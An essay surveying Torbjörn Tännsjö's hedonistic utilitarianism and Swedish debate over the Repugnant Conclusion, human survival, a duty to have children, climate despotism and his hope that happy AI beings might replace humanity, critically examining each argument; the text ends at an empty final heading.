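# Torbjörn Tännsjö on future populations, happiness and superintelligence in Swedish debate

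## Tännsjö's utilitarianism and the Swedish dispute over human survival, 1955 to 1997

Torbjörn Tännsjö (born 1946) is a Swedish moral philosopher, and one of the few in the country who regularly argue in the newspapers. He was associate professor at Stockholm University from 1976 to 1993, held a professorship in Gothenburg from 1995, and took up the chair of practical philosophy at Stockholm in 2002. He is also affiliated professor of medical ethics at the Karolinska Institute, the medical university in Stockholm. His views on abortion, euthanasia and other questions of life and death have made him controversial among doctors and Sweden's Christian Democrats. He has belonged to the Left Party since 1970. His positions in these controversies all rest on hedonistic utilitarianism, the subject of his 1998 book of the same name. He also uses this theory to answer how many people there should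 be and whether humanity should continue to exist.

### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative results in a greater sum of pleasure minus pain. It is "hedonistic" because it holds that only the felt quality of experience counts in itself. Knowledge, beauty and friendship matter through the pleasure they bring and the pain they spare us. The sum is not limited to people who already exist or to the present century, so a happy child who comes into the world adds to it just as an equally large gain to a living person does.

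This leads to the total view, on which a population is better the greater its sum of well-being, so that adding happy lives makes the world better. If there are n people, and wᵢ stands for the lifetime well-being of person number i, the value W of the population is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A life worth living, one that contains more well-being than suffering, adds to the sum, and a life with more suffering than well-being subtracts from it. If everyone has the same level of well-being w, the formula simplifies to W = n × w, so a larger population can make up for lower well-being. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick came close to stating this when he wrote that, on utilitarian principles, population should grow to the point where total happiness, rather than average happiness, is greatest.

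The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the implication the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, for any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, there must be some much larger population that is better, other things being equal, although its members have lives barely worth living. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Tännsjö wrote with Gustaf Arrhenius and Jesper Ryberg, labels the two populations A and Z.

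Suppose population A has ten billion people at level 100, which gives a sum of 1,000 billion units. Population Z has 2,000 billion people at level 1, just above the point where a life ceases to be worth living. Its sum is 2,000 billion units, twice as much, so Z is the better population. If the people in A were at level 1,000 instead, their sum would be 10,000 billion units, but a Z with more than 10,000 billion people at level 1 would still have a larger one. However good the lives in A are, Z will have the larger sum if it has enough people, even if their lives are only barely worth living.

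Ranking populations by their average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since A then beats Z by 100 to 1. But it also implies that we would improve a world containing one person under constant torture by adding millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder. Hardly anyone accepts that, and the other solutions philosophers have proposed have their own problems. Parfit thought the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable but never found a theory that avoided it without creating other difficulties. Tännsjö accepts it, and in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* he argues that there is nothing repugnant about it as such.

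Populations A and Z can each be spread over many generations, so the arithmetic also applies to human survival. Ten generations of ten billion people at level 100 come to 10,000 billion units. Two thousand generations of the same size at level 1 come to 20,000 billion. On the total view, the longer history is better, even though each life in it is at a much lower level.

### Whether it is good that humanity survives

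Kalle Grill (2015) imagines a black hole that appears close to the Earth and swallows it within a microsecond, before any living being has time to feel pain or fear. Grill takes it for granted that this would be a great tragedy and asks why. On the total view, it is a tragedy if the lives that would have followed would have contained more happiness than suffering overall.

That answer depends on a forecast of how future lives will go and on three claims about value: happiness has positive value beyond the absence of pain, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, and more happiness is always better, however many happy people already exist. Long before Grill wrote, some of the best-known philosophers writing in Swedish had declined to give the utilitarian's answer, though they disagreed with different parts of it.

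Ingemar Hedenius (1908–1982), professor in Uppsala, was a kind of utilitarian. In *Fyra dygder* ("Four virtues", 1955) he adopted the English philosopher G. E. Moore's rule that an act is right if and only if no possible alternative has better effects. Petersson (2009) shows in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* that he rejected the hedonistic version. Hedenius argued that amounts of pleasure can be estimated only vaguely and intuitively, that value does not grow in proportion to the surplus of pleasure, and that a thing can be pleasant and still be bad. In later essays he listed knowledge, love, friendship and the experience of beauty as good in themselves.

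In one essay in the 1955 book, Hedenius asked whether life as a whole is good. A utilitarian ought to answer with a calculation, but he conceded that we know too little of the past and the future for anyone to make one that meets even modest standards. He then argued that no calculation is needed, because some evils are too great to be weighed against goods. His examples include hopeless humiliation and a child slowly tormented to death. He could not see how all the beauty in the world, or the happiness of other people, could counterbalance such things. He called this principle "the norm of the weight of evil" (*normen om det ondas vikt*). Since evils of that order have occurred on a large scale, he concluded that human life as a whole is bad.

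Hedenius thought that happiness could outweigh ordinary evils, but not every evil. He was therefore not a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks that we should only minimise suffering and give happiness no weight. Petersson suggests that we picture the worst evils as an infinite number of units on the bad side of the scale. In the formula above, one tormented child would then set W at minus infinity, and no later term could raise it. Taken literally, this implies that a second tormented child would make nothing worse, because a sum of minus infinity cannot fall any further. Hedenius cannot have meant this, since he held that an evil is greater the more people it affects. It fits his view better to compare worlds first by the worst suffering in them, and by happiness only when they are equal in that respect.

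Together with his utilitarianism, the norm led him to a conclusion he found absurd: anyone who could kill all of humanity quickly enough ought to do it. He never gave up the norm, but he tried to avoid the conclusion in other ways. In 1955 he gave past suffering less weight than present suffering and denied that his own era had any right to make its verdict on life the final one. In a later reply to Bergström, he exempted life as a whole from the utilitarian rule because, he argued, we cannot endure applying it consistently.

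The Stockholm philosopher Lars Bergström (born 1935) thought that Hedenius had no need to escape. In *The consequences of pessimism*, Bergström (1978) found the norm of the weight of evil "rather plausible" and supported it with his own argument that suffering seems to add up in a way that happiness does not. He could see no great difference between 10 and 100 future generations if all of them are completely happy, but a substantial difference if they are unhappy.

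On the total view, the difference in value between ten generations and a hundred is equally large whether the generations are happy or unhappy. If each happy generation is worth g and each unhappy one minus g, the ninety extra generations add 90g in the first case and subtract 90g in the second. Bergström therefore disputes the claim that more happiness is always better, or at least that it goes on being better at the same rate. He did not deny in 1978 that happiness counts, since he wrote that a future with more good than evil in it has positive value for its own sake.

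The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for theories like this, on which each further happy life adds less value than the one before. A population of a million very happy people and one unhappy person looks good. But if both numbers keep growing in the same proportion, the value of the happy lives approaches a ceiling, while the badness of the unhappy ones grows without limit. At some size the population becomes bad, even though the proportion of happy people hasn't changed. For Bergström's generations, this means that a short history can be good and a longer one with the same mixture of lives can be bad. On the total view, a good population stays good when it is multiplied, because its value is multiplied by the same factor.

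Bergström's simpler objection to Hedenius's conclusion in favour of extermination was that we cannot prevent humanity from having existed, only shorten its existence. If history as a whole contains more evil than good, nothing follows about the part that remains. Even someone who expects that part to be bad need not favour ending it, because we may still be able to bring about a good future, in which case we ought to do so. Bergström granted that extermination does seem to follow from the much darker doctrine that nearly all human lives are and must be worse than nothing, but only with further assumptions, and he found that doctrine less believable than the milder kinds of pessimism.

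Simon Knutsson (2019), a Swedish philosopher who has translated the essay into English, pressed Bergström on the word "can" in an interview more than forty years later. Bergström answered that he had meant an action open to many people together, and he conceded that Hedenius should have replied that he himself had no such action available. In the same interview Bergström said that he agreed with what philosophers now call the Asymmetry, which is roughly the view that further happy beings do not make the world better, while further beings with negative well-being make it worse. This goes beyond his 1978 claim that there is "no great difference" between 10 and 100 happy generations, which still allows the first few to have some value. If new happy lives add nothing, then the happiness of future generations does not count in favour of their existence, and even a splendid future for them would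 be no better than an empty one. That is hard to reconcile with his advice to Hedenius, which assumed that a good future is better than none.

Bergström was a doubtful utilitarian when he wrote the 1978 essay, and has since moved to something close to common-sense morality. He had also taught Tännsjö informally. In *Tännsjös recept för mänskligheten*, a review of Tännsjö's book on world government, Bergström (2025) calls him a friend with whom he often disagrees about philosophy.

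In 1997 Georg Henrik von Wright (1916–2003), the Finnish philosopher who had succeeded Ludwig Wittgenstein at Cambridge and who wrote for a wide readership in Swedish, published a set of replies in the volume *Framsteg, myt, rationalitet* ("Progress, myth, rationality"). He wrote that he could not agree with "Leslie (kanske också Tännsjö)", Leslie and perhaps also Tännsjö, that it is "scandalous" when some people, including philosophers, do not feel able to answer Yes to the question whether it is good that humanity survives. Knutsson (2016), who thinks that preventing extreme suffering should come before securing humanity's survival, quotes the sentence in support of taking such doubts seriously. The names appear in the Swedish text, which Knutsson prints along with an English version that leaves out a few words.

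Von Wright's claim is weaker than those of Hedenius and Bergström. He defends people who withhold a Yes, which commits him neither to withholding it himself nor to answering No. He rejects the demand that any decent thinker must accept that happiness counts, that it can outweigh suffering and that more of it is better, together with a hopeful forecast, and so answer Yes. In the sentence, he does not deny any of these claims about happiness.

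John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, had made that demand in *The End of the World*, where he complained that a great many philosophers see no moral reason to preserve humanity. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 40 per cent. He had first guessed about 5 per cent, but raised the figure because of the doomsday argument. According to this probabilistic argument, we should not expect to be among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, and should therefore think an early end more likely.

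Von Wright didn't name a work by Tännsjö. The most likely candidate is *Doom soon?* (Tännsjö 1997), a critical notice of Leslie's book in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. It appeared in the same year as von Wright's replies and links Tännsjö with Leslie, as the parenthesis does. This identification is a conjecture, because von Wright may have been replying to a conversation or another contribution, and his "perhaps" suggests that he was unsure where Tännsjö stood. According to its abstract, the notice is sympathetic to the main thrust of Leslie's argument, which is a weaker position than calling the doubters a scandal.

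Tännsjö's two criticisms of the book were that the doomsday argument was unconvincing and that Leslie had neglected the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö disputed none of the three claims about value, and the second criticism is a fair one to put to an ally. If the happiness of people not yet born is a reason to keep humanity in existence, it is also a reason to have more of them. Adding up happiness in this way makes a long future better than a short one, but it also makes Z better than A.

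## Whether there should be many more people, 2002 to 2021

The claim that there should be more people can mean that more should be alive at once, that humanity should last for more generations, or that individuals have a duty to have children. Tännsjö has defended all three. The total view directly supports the first two, other things being equal. A duty to have children needs further premises about the burdens a child places on its parents and others, and about what the parents could do instead.

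### The steps from A to Z

In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2002) argued that the vast population Z is better than the much smaller and happier population A. When he restated the case in 2020, he explained that if one world is better than another, someone who can produce either without killing anyone or breaking a promise ought to produce the better one.

His main argument moves from A to Z in steps. Parfit supplied the elements of the argument but never used them to defend the conclusion. The philosopher Michael Huemer published a similar argument in 2008. Tännsjö gives no figures, but suppose that the ten billion people in A are at level 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds another ten billion people at level 50. Everyone who already existed gains, and the newcomers are glad to have their lives. The next change puts all twenty billion at level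 76. The original people lose 25 units each and the newcomers gain 26, so the worse off gain more than the better off lose, and all twenty billion are now equal. At the same time, another twenty billion people are added at a lower level, and the process repeats. If each round doubles the population and leaves people at about three quarters of their previous level, sixteen rounds turn ten billion people at level 100 into roughly 655,000 billion at level 1. The sum of well-being grows more than six hundredfold.

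An egalitarian may dislike the additions because each one creates a new inequality. Tännsjö replies that the added people would not otherwise have existed and so have nothing to complain about. Someone who ranks populations by their average will also reject the first change, which lowers the average from 100 to 75.5. But they must then accept the absurd results this ranking gives when everyone's life is terrible.

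An objection to the chain as a whole is harder to answer. Each levelling counts as an improvement because of what happens to the people who exist both before and after it. But if we compare A directly with Z in the same way, the original ten billion exist in both worlds and lose 99 units each. To reach his conclusion, Tännsjö needs "better than" to be transitive: if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. The philosopher Stuart Rachels avoids the conclusion by denying this. Tännsjö finds that unacceptable, because he believes that one state of affairs is better than another only if it contains a larger definite amount of value. Anyone who shares this belief can reject his conclusion only by finding a step at which value is lost. But someone who thinks that the value of an outcome depends partly on what we compare it with, and on who gains or loses, has no reason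 to share it.

Many people will still feel that A must be better, and Tännsjö tries to explain the feeling away. He says we may be asking which world we would rather live in. He considers that irrelevant, and adds that if it did matter, we would have to take into account that we would probably exist in Z and almost certainly not in A. He also says we are bad at imagining very large numbers. Finally, he suggests thinking of A as a happy ending, in which ten billion people use up all the resources, and of Z as a continuation of sentient life for millions of years.

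The last comparison is persuasive, but it changes two things at once. Z now has more generations as well as more lives, so a reader may prefer it out of concern for humanity's survival rather than for the sum of happiness. A test of the Repugnant Conclusion itself should have A and Z last equally long. Tännsjö also grants that explaining away the feeling against Z does not give us a reliable intuition in its favour, so the positive case for Z has to depend on the steps.

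### Whether ordinary lives are barely worth living

Tännsjö also tries to make Z look less bad by suggesting that we may already live in such a world. The ups and downs of an ordinary life in a well-ordered state perhaps add up to +1 hedon, his name for a unit of happiness. He imagines an A world of ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and experience 1,000 hedons each over eighty years. In the corresponding Z world, billions upon billions of people like us spend a third of their lives asleep, a third in anxiety or grief and a third quite happy, for a total of +1 each. He doubts that anyone would find it repugnant to prefer the human world.

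Thomas Søbirk Petersen of Roskilde University in Denmark attacked the 2002 version of this idea in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*. He asks us to imagine a privileged person who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis for chess and darts, which he enjoys much less. This person's life is significantly worse, yet surely still worth living. But if it had been barely worth living before the accident, it would not be worth living afterwards. Tännsjö had answered cases like this by reporting that members of a disability organisation told him their lives were different but no worse after a period of adaptation. Petersen accepts that this is often true, but not that it always is. He had taught philosophy at a day centre for mentally ill people, and everyone he talked to there said their lives were much worse than before the illness but, with treatment, still worth living.

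These reports do not measure happiness, but they count against the claim that privileged lives in general are just above zero. If it were true, some of the people at the centre would have to be wrong, either about how much worse their lives had become or about their lives still being worth living. Petersen also points out that "barely worth living" can describe a life whose total happiness is barely positive or a life in which every day is barely positive, which may add up to a good deal over eighty years. The first kind of life might contain nothing good or bad except a single pleasant moment, and no privileged life is like that.

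This second criticism is less damaging. In 2020 Tännsjö explicitly used the lifetime total, and he needs only some ordinary-looking lives to have a total near zero. He holds that if the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant as such, it must seem repugnant in every concrete version, and he offers the whales as a version in which it doesn't. He also now has a better answer to Petersen's complaint that we can compare A with Z even if we cannot imagine the lives in A. The people in A could live much as we do, but for many hundreds of years.

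Petersen sides with Tännsjö on one point. Gustaf Arrhenius had argued that even if people today have very low welfare, it is obviously better to make the same number of people very happy than to add a huge number at the present level. Petersen doubts that this is obvious. He asks whether it would be better to give your seventy-year-old father a drug that makes him very happy until he is 120, or to have a child with a life like your own.

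Petersen weakens the suggestion that we live in Z but not the steps from A to Z, since none of them depends on how good our own lives are. The whale example is of limited use too, because a hedonistic utilitarian must also prefer a large enough Z in which people have only muzak and potatoes, Parfit's example of a drab existence, to an A full of Mozart. Tännsjö says that our discomfort with this version is about "higher" pleasures, and that another total view could give these extra weight. His own theory does not, so he has to accept the drab version as well.

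### Meat, and the risk of being close to zero

Tännsjö had taken a more positive view of ordinary lives in an interview with Lotta Engzell Larsson in the Swedish magazine Fokus on 28 March 2008. He said that eating meat is not wrong if we give the animals a good life and a good death, and that by boycotting meat we signal that the animals should not exist. He thought few lives, animal or human, were so bad that it would have been better if they had never existed. His argument applies the claim about more beings at once to livestock, because demand for meat brings into the world animals that would otherwise never have lived.

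Simon Rosenqvist, who is sympathetic to hedonistic utilitarianism, used Tännsjö's own theory against him. In *Varför Tännsjö bör bli vegetarian* ("Why Tännsjö ought to become a vegetarian"), Rosenqvist (2014) set out three statements:

- Humans on average live lives barely worth living.
- Animals in the meat industry on average live lives worth living.
- Human lives are considerably more worth living than the lives of those animals.

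If humans are only just above zero and the animals are considerably lower, the animals must be below zero. Rosenqvist thinks that everyone accepts the third statement, and that Tännsjö needs the first to make the Repugnant Conclusion acceptable. He concludes that Tännsjö should give up the second and stop eating meat. Rosenqvist ends by asking Tännsjö whether he agrees, but the next issue of the journal, Filosofisk tidskrift (2014), lists no reply from Tännsjö among its articles.

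Tännsjö could reply by rejecting the third statement, since a hedonist has no reason to assume that humans are happier than other animals, and the whales he describes are a thousand times happier than we are. But that example doesn't extend to broiler chickens in crowded sheds. He could also say that he defended meat only from animals with good lives, which would leave most of the industry undefended. He doesn't strictly need the first statement either, because the steps from A to Z work without it.

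Rosenqvist's objection raises a problem that goes beyond meat. Tännsjö places ordinary lives close to zero to make Z look acceptable, but his argument that there should be more of them requires them to be safely above zero. If he puts the average life at +1 and it is really at −1, every additional billion people makes the world worse by as much as he thought it would make it better. In 2008 he said that few lives are that bad, but by 2020 he was suggesting that perhaps many ordinary lives are "worth not living".

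### A duty to have children

In 2015 the American news site Vox commissioned an essay from Tännsjö on the Repugnant Conclusion and then declined to run it. Gawker published it with his permission as *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish*. Tännsjö begins by telling the reader, "You should have kids." He argues that most people's lives are happy on balance and that we have a duty to maximise happiness, so we are obliged to make the world as populated as it can be. He adds that we must not threaten humanity's future by overpopulating the planet, make existing lives worth not living, or create such lives. He recommends signing up for sperm banks and having another child when we can take care of it, but admits that it is hard to know where to draw the line in individual cases.

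Tännsjö argues mostly against actualism, the view that only people who exist at some time count morally, so nobody can complain about not having been created. He objects that Adam and Eve would then have done nothing wrong by remaining childless, although billions of happy people would have missed out on existence. His other example is someone who can have a child at 15, in poverty, or a different child at 35, in comfort. An actualist cannot fault the early birth, because the child is glad to exist, yet it seems clear that the parent ought to wait.

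The example of waiting is a good objection to actualism but does not establish a duty to have children. It compares two possible children, and we can agree that a prospective parent should choose the happier life without agreeing that anyone has to become a parent. Only the Adam and Eve example directly addresses whether anyone does, and six years later, in *Who Cares?* (2021), Tännsjö conceded that this type of argument seems to presuppose what it should prove.

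Even on Tännsjö's own theory, the duty to have children is weaker than it sounds. Having a child is right only if the child's lifetime well-being plus the net effect on everyone else is at least as large as the gain from the best thing the parents could do instead. If the ups and downs of an ordinary life nearly cancel out, leaving the child's lifetime well-being at about +1, small changes in the parents' happiness can outweigh it. Counting the child's descendants could change the answer, but the case would then rest on future generations rather than on this child's happiness.

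Grist quotes two reasons that Ezra Klein, Vox's editor-in-chief, gave for the rejection. He was very uncomfortable telling anyone that they must "bear child after child" from first fertility to menopause, and he did not think Tännsjö had argued well enough to support such a sweeping conclusion. He also said that Vox had dropped a planned section for provocative arguments. The first reason misdescribes the essay, in which Tännsjö says that a fifteen-year-old ought to wait, though his phrase "as many people as possible" makes Klein's reading understandable. The example of waiting does not by itself establish a duty to reproduce, which supports Klein's second reason.

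The editor who had commissioned the piece gave a different explanation. Colleagues feared that readers would take it as opposition to abortion rights and birth control, which the editor knew Tännsjö did not intend. The essay mentions neither. Writing in Swedish, Tännsjö had defended access to abortion in an unusually hard case. After reports from Eskilstuna that women were aborting female foetuses, Tännsjö (2009) urged readers not to trust their gut feeling in *Därför ska det vara tillåtet att abortera flickfoster* ("Why it should be permitted to abort female foetuses"). Contraception fits his theory when it lets a parent have a happier child later. When it means one fewer happy person and nothing makes up for the loss, the theory counts against using it, though a moral reason against a private choice is not by itself a reason to prohibit it.

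### Survival through despotism

Tännsjö's best-known statement about survival in the Swedish press is an article in Dagens Nyheter, Sweden's leading morning paper. It appeared shortly before 4 December 2018, when the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on it under the headline *Swedish Philosopher Bashed for Demanding 'Global Climate Dictatorship'*. Tännsjö wrote that a democratic world government would be the best answer to climate change but would take hundreds of years to build. According to passages quoted by the hostile Swedish blog Cornucopia, a global government may have to come about through a coup, a kind of "existential leap" in which sovereign states cease to exist. He hoped that some existing global body would take command once the seas had risen by several metres and refugee movements and food supplies had become acute problems, and thought that democracy could come later.

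Tännsjö called global despotism a prediction about how humanity will survive, if it does, and hoped the prediction would come true, but "demanding" is too strong a word for his position. The columnist Johan Hakelius replied in Expressen that despotism is only a finer word for dictatorship, and asked whether the regime would imprison people who resisted, put them under house arrest or kill them. Cornucopia objected that most countries are already dictatorships and have not cut their emissions, while some democracies have. This misses Tännsjö's reason for wanting a single government, which is that he thinks each state, democratic or not, gains from leaving the sacrifices to others, and that only a power above them all can force everyone to contribute. Hakelius's question is harder to dismiss, because a government with that power would need to use it against people as well as states.

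Tännsjö later moved away from the coup. In *Från despoti till demokrati* ("From despotism to democracy", 2024), he explains that he offers no plan because successful revolutions take everyone by surprise, so we can reasonably hope for one but not plan when it will happen. Bergström (2025) notes that Tännsjö rejects revolution, coup and negotiation as routes in the book, and is left hoping that a despotism will emerge from some existing global organisation.

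*Who Cares?* is about why humanity's survival should justify such a sacrifice. Tännsjö suspects that many people, including politicians, do nothing about global heating because they think extinction would not matter. He tries to refute pessimists, who think that life is not worth living, as well as actualists, and deep ecologists, who value species and not the individuals in them. He counts von Wright among the actualists and recalls that von Wright once argued against Tännsjö's population ethics that human extinction would be "pipa snus", a trifle, since nobody would be left to lament it. This claim is bolder than the one von Wright published in 1997.

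Against the pessimists, Tännsjö offers what he calls an evolutionary speculation. Creatures who are happy on the whole want to go on living, so natural selection should have given us lives with a modest surplus of happiness, with our heads "just above the water". He concedes that a false belief in one's own happiness would have the same effect on survival, but thinks it is easier for nature to make us happy. At best, the argument explains why lives tend to be positive, but not how far above zero they are or whether lives in an overheated world under emergency rule would be positive too.

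Tännsjö argues from the total view that, at each moment, we should be as many as possible without endangering our continued existence. This rule favours more generations over more people at once, because a longer future can contain more lives in total. Twenty billion people per generation for a hundred generations make 2,000 billion lives, while eight billion for a thousand generations make 8,000 billion. If everyone is equally well off, the second case has four times the total well-being. Tännsjö believes that the Earth can sustain at least ten billion people if we leave the carbon in the ground, but he writes that we are already far too many if we don't.

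By the same reasoning, he accepts measures even harsher than despotism. If climate collapse leaves only one habitable country, he thinks its inhabitants may shut out refugees, provided that letting them in would doom everyone and that the survivors keep humanity going. He borrows Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit considers the difference between the two wars much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all later human history. Tännsjö focuses on climate but does not claim that it is a worse threat than nuclear war or artificial intelligence, and he says that many of his arguments apply to those as well.

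He quotes a serious objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who warns that a single world government could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. Tännsjö responds by asking whether we should then prefer to go extinct. On the total view, the answer depends on how long the despotism lasts and how people live under it. A bad century matters little compared with a million good years. But if the regime cannot be removed and makes most lives worse than nothing, every further generation lowers the sum of well-being, and survival is worse than extinction.

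### Survival without a larger sum

Grill (2015), in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv* ("The end of humanity from the perspective of population axiology"), wants to explain why extinction is a tragedy without accepting that we have reason to create more people. He imagines that a nuclear war in 2028 wipes out a humanity that would otherwise have lasted until a meteor strike in 2358. If ten billion people are alive at a time and each lives eighty years, just over 40 billion lives never begin. Grill doubts that these missing lives explain the loss, because we would then have reason to create people whenever their lives would be good and creating them harmed nobody else on balance. It would also be better to create someone at welfare level 100 than to raise an existing person from 1 to 100, since this adds 100 units instead of 99. Grill finds both results strange,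 but Tännsjö accepts the reasoning behind them.

Grill turns to the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka, who proposed in 1983 that each life adds less value the more people there are. Hurka calculates the value of the population at each moment and then adds up the moments, so it matters how people are spread over time. But this seems to imply that we could improve a population by letting people with poor lives die when we could save them. Grill therefore prefers to count whole lives, but he finds that no theory based only on the welfare in those lives captures what extinction destroys. He concludes that humanity's continued existence has a value of its own, distinct from welfare, though enough suffering could outweigh it.

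Suppose that 100 billion people, all equally happy, could live either in one generation or in ten successive generations of ten billion. For Tännsjö, the two histories are equally good, because total happiness is the same. On Grill's proposal, the longer history is better. His view favours more generations but not more people at once, and it gives no one a duty to have children beyond what it takes to keep humanity going. He does not say how much a further century is worth, so his proposal cannot determine how much hardship we should endure for it.

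Grill does not discuss Tännsjö, but Tännsjö's attack on deep ecology in *Who Cares?* also applies to Grill's proposal. Tännsjö argues that the death of the last member of a species is bad if it deprives that individual of happy years, but that the end of the species does not in itself make the death worse. If he is right, humanity's continued existence has no value apart from the happiness in it. Grill designed his black hole case to elicit the opposite intuition, and someone who shares that intuition can reject Tännsjö's verdict on the last individual without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

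## The argument that humans should give way to happier beings

Tännsjö wants humanity to survive climate change even if that requires despotism, yet he also hopes that other beings will one day replace us. He said so in Dagens Nyheter on 8 May 2016, in an article headlined "Därför blir universum en bättre plats när människan är borta" ("Why the universe will be a better place when humans are gone"). Knutsson translated the central passage into English in *The world destruction argument* (2019) and noted that Tännsjö had expressed a similar view in *Doom soon?* (1997). The two hopes are compatible because on the total view it makes no difference which species has the happiness. In the passage, the improvement comes from the beings who take our place, although the headline suggests that our absence would itself be an improvement.

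### From one death to the replacement of a species

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The death of an individual is "instrumentally valuable". It makes room for new people, who see the world with fresh eyes and enjoy life more than someone old and tired.
2. What holds for an individual also holds for a species.
3. Suppose that we could replace humans with beings who are wiser, more peaceful and more innovative, who live far better lives and who cope better with existential threats.
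4. In that case, we should step down in their favour.
5. The process will probably start with genetically improved beings and continue with artificial intelligences, whose construction allows the number of happy beings in the universe to grow exponentially.

Step 2 is a reconstruction, since the translated passage goes straight from Tännsjö's own death to the replacement of humans. Step 5 is a forecast that he introduces as a guess. He ends by describing a starry sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot", with new skies behind each one, and invites readers to rejoice with those who will "hopefully" take humans' place.

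In this passage, Tännsjö writes about artificial intelligences and robots, not superintelligence. He describes beings who are far more innovative than we are and better at avoiding extinction, but he does not say that they would outdo us in practically every field. Their abilities matter mainly because they keep a happy population going. A fairly simple machine in constant bliss could add far more to total happiness by its own existence than a superintelligence that felt nothing.

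The step from the individual to the species is weak. An old person's death makes room for others because homes, food and work are limited, and because the old person may have little enjoyment left. Humanity does not grow tired in this way, since each new generation experiences life afresh. Humans may also not need to make room, since a universe with space for exponentially many robots presumably has space for one planet of humans. On the total view, humans and happy robots together are better than the same robots alone. Tännsjö therefore needs the further claim that the resources we use would produce more happiness in our successors than in us.

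The American philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, also argues that we should develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. In his view, nothing better could happen to us or to other living things. If the machines were intelligent but felt nothing, a hedonistic utilitarian could justify our extinction only by the suffering it would spare humans and other animals.

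### Whether machines can be happy

Tännsjö's conclusion holds only if machines can be sentient, their happiness adds to the total as ours does, and the transition does not lose more happiness than it creates.

In *Artificiella medvetanden är vår största etiska risk* ("Artificial consciousnesses are our greatest ethical risk"), published in Filosofisk tidskrift, Paul Conrad Samuelsson (2019) defended the possibility of sentient machines. He argued that if physical processes in the brain produce consciousness, similar digital processes should be able to do so. He admitted that this rests on four hypotheses: materialism, functionalism (the view that what matters for a mind is how its parts work together, not what they are made of), the description of the brain as a neural network, and the claim that artificial networks can work in the same way as biological ones. He thought each had a significant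 chance of being true. If each had a 70 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent.

Samuelsson also answered John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a rule book to produce correct answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Samuelsson replied that the man fails to learn because he never sees what prompts the messages or what follows from his answers. A neural network gets feedback on each attempt and is more like a child picking up a language. This is a reasonable reply about understanding, but a system could understand Chinese without feeling anything.

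He answered the objection that computers lack pain receptors by saying that a computer can process video without a camera, so pain might not need a physical receptor either. He treated the capacity for consciousness and the capacity for suffering as roughly the same problem. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen separates them in a podcast episode by Qureshi and Wiblin. Mogensen suggests that AI systems might have conscious experiences that never feel good or bad, which would make them "literally emotionless robots", or that they might be sophisticated agents with no experience at all. Tännsjö's robots would therefore be blissful only if they had experiences and those experiences felt good.

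The British philosopher David Pearce doubts that digital computers will have experiences at all. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, he discusses how separate processes can combine into one unified experience, which he thinks digital computers cannot achieve. If he is right, a sky full of robots would contain no subjects who could enjoy anything. His doubt does not apply to Tännsjö's genetically improved beings, since they would have biological brains.

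Ten years after the replacement article, Tännsjö returned to artificial intelligence in a Fokus piece about music, *Kan AI komponera bra musik?* ("Can AI compose good music?") (Tännsjö, 2026). He considered an argument he attributed to sceptics: all good music expresses feelings, attitudes or beliefs, only someone who has these can create music that expresses them, and AI has none, so it cannot produce good music. He found the argument valid but objected to the claim that only someone with feelings can create music that expresses them.

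He distinguished what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. His example is a visitor to Italy who asks for "aqua calda" on a hot day, hoping for cold water. The Italian word *calda* means hot but resembles the Swedish word for cold. Similarly, a piece of music might express grief although its composer felt none. This objection works whether or not machines have feelings, so it doesn't support the premise that they can be happy. If anything, it is a reason for caution in detecting sentience, because a machine that writes joyful music need not be joyful.

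### How likely sentience has to be

Tännsjö attaches no numbers to his argument, but invented ones show how much uncertainty it can tolerate. Suppose that the future contains 100 billion units of well-being if humans continue. If machines replace us and turn out to be sentient and happy, it contains 5,000 billion. If they feel nothing, it contains zero. Let p be the probability that they are sentient and happy. Replacement then has the higher expected value when

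p × 5,000 > 100

which is true whenever p is above 2 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, replacement has an expected value of 500 billion units, five times as much as the human future, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that it would extinguish all happiness. With Samuelsson's four hypotheses, each could have a probability as low as 38 per cent and the product would still be just above 2 per cent, though this leaves out Mogensen's point that a conscious machine may feel neither good nor bad.

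The result comes almost entirely from the size of the machine future. If that future were worth 50,000 billion units instead, a probability of 0.2 per cent would be enough. Imagining a large enough number of robots can make almost any doubt about their happiness look unimportant. Hedonistic utilitarianism as Tännsjö defines it judges acts by what actually happens, so replacement would be right if the machines were happy and wrong if they were not. Expected value is only a guide for people who have to decide without knowing whether the machines would be happy.

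The calculation also assumes that each new happy life adds value. Grill remarks that it is close to a tautology to say a life is better if it goes better, but far from obvious that it is bad when a life never begins, since most of our moral thinking starts from lives that exist. If happy machines add no value by existing, as Bergström's later view implies, the 5,000 billion drops to zero and no probability of sentience can justify the exchange. The assumption is harder to assess for digital minds because they could be copied. Someone who accepts that a million different happy people are a million times better than one may still doubt that the same is true of a million identical copies having the same experience. On Tännsjö's theory, the answer depends only on whether the copies have a million experiences or one.

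### Machines that suffer

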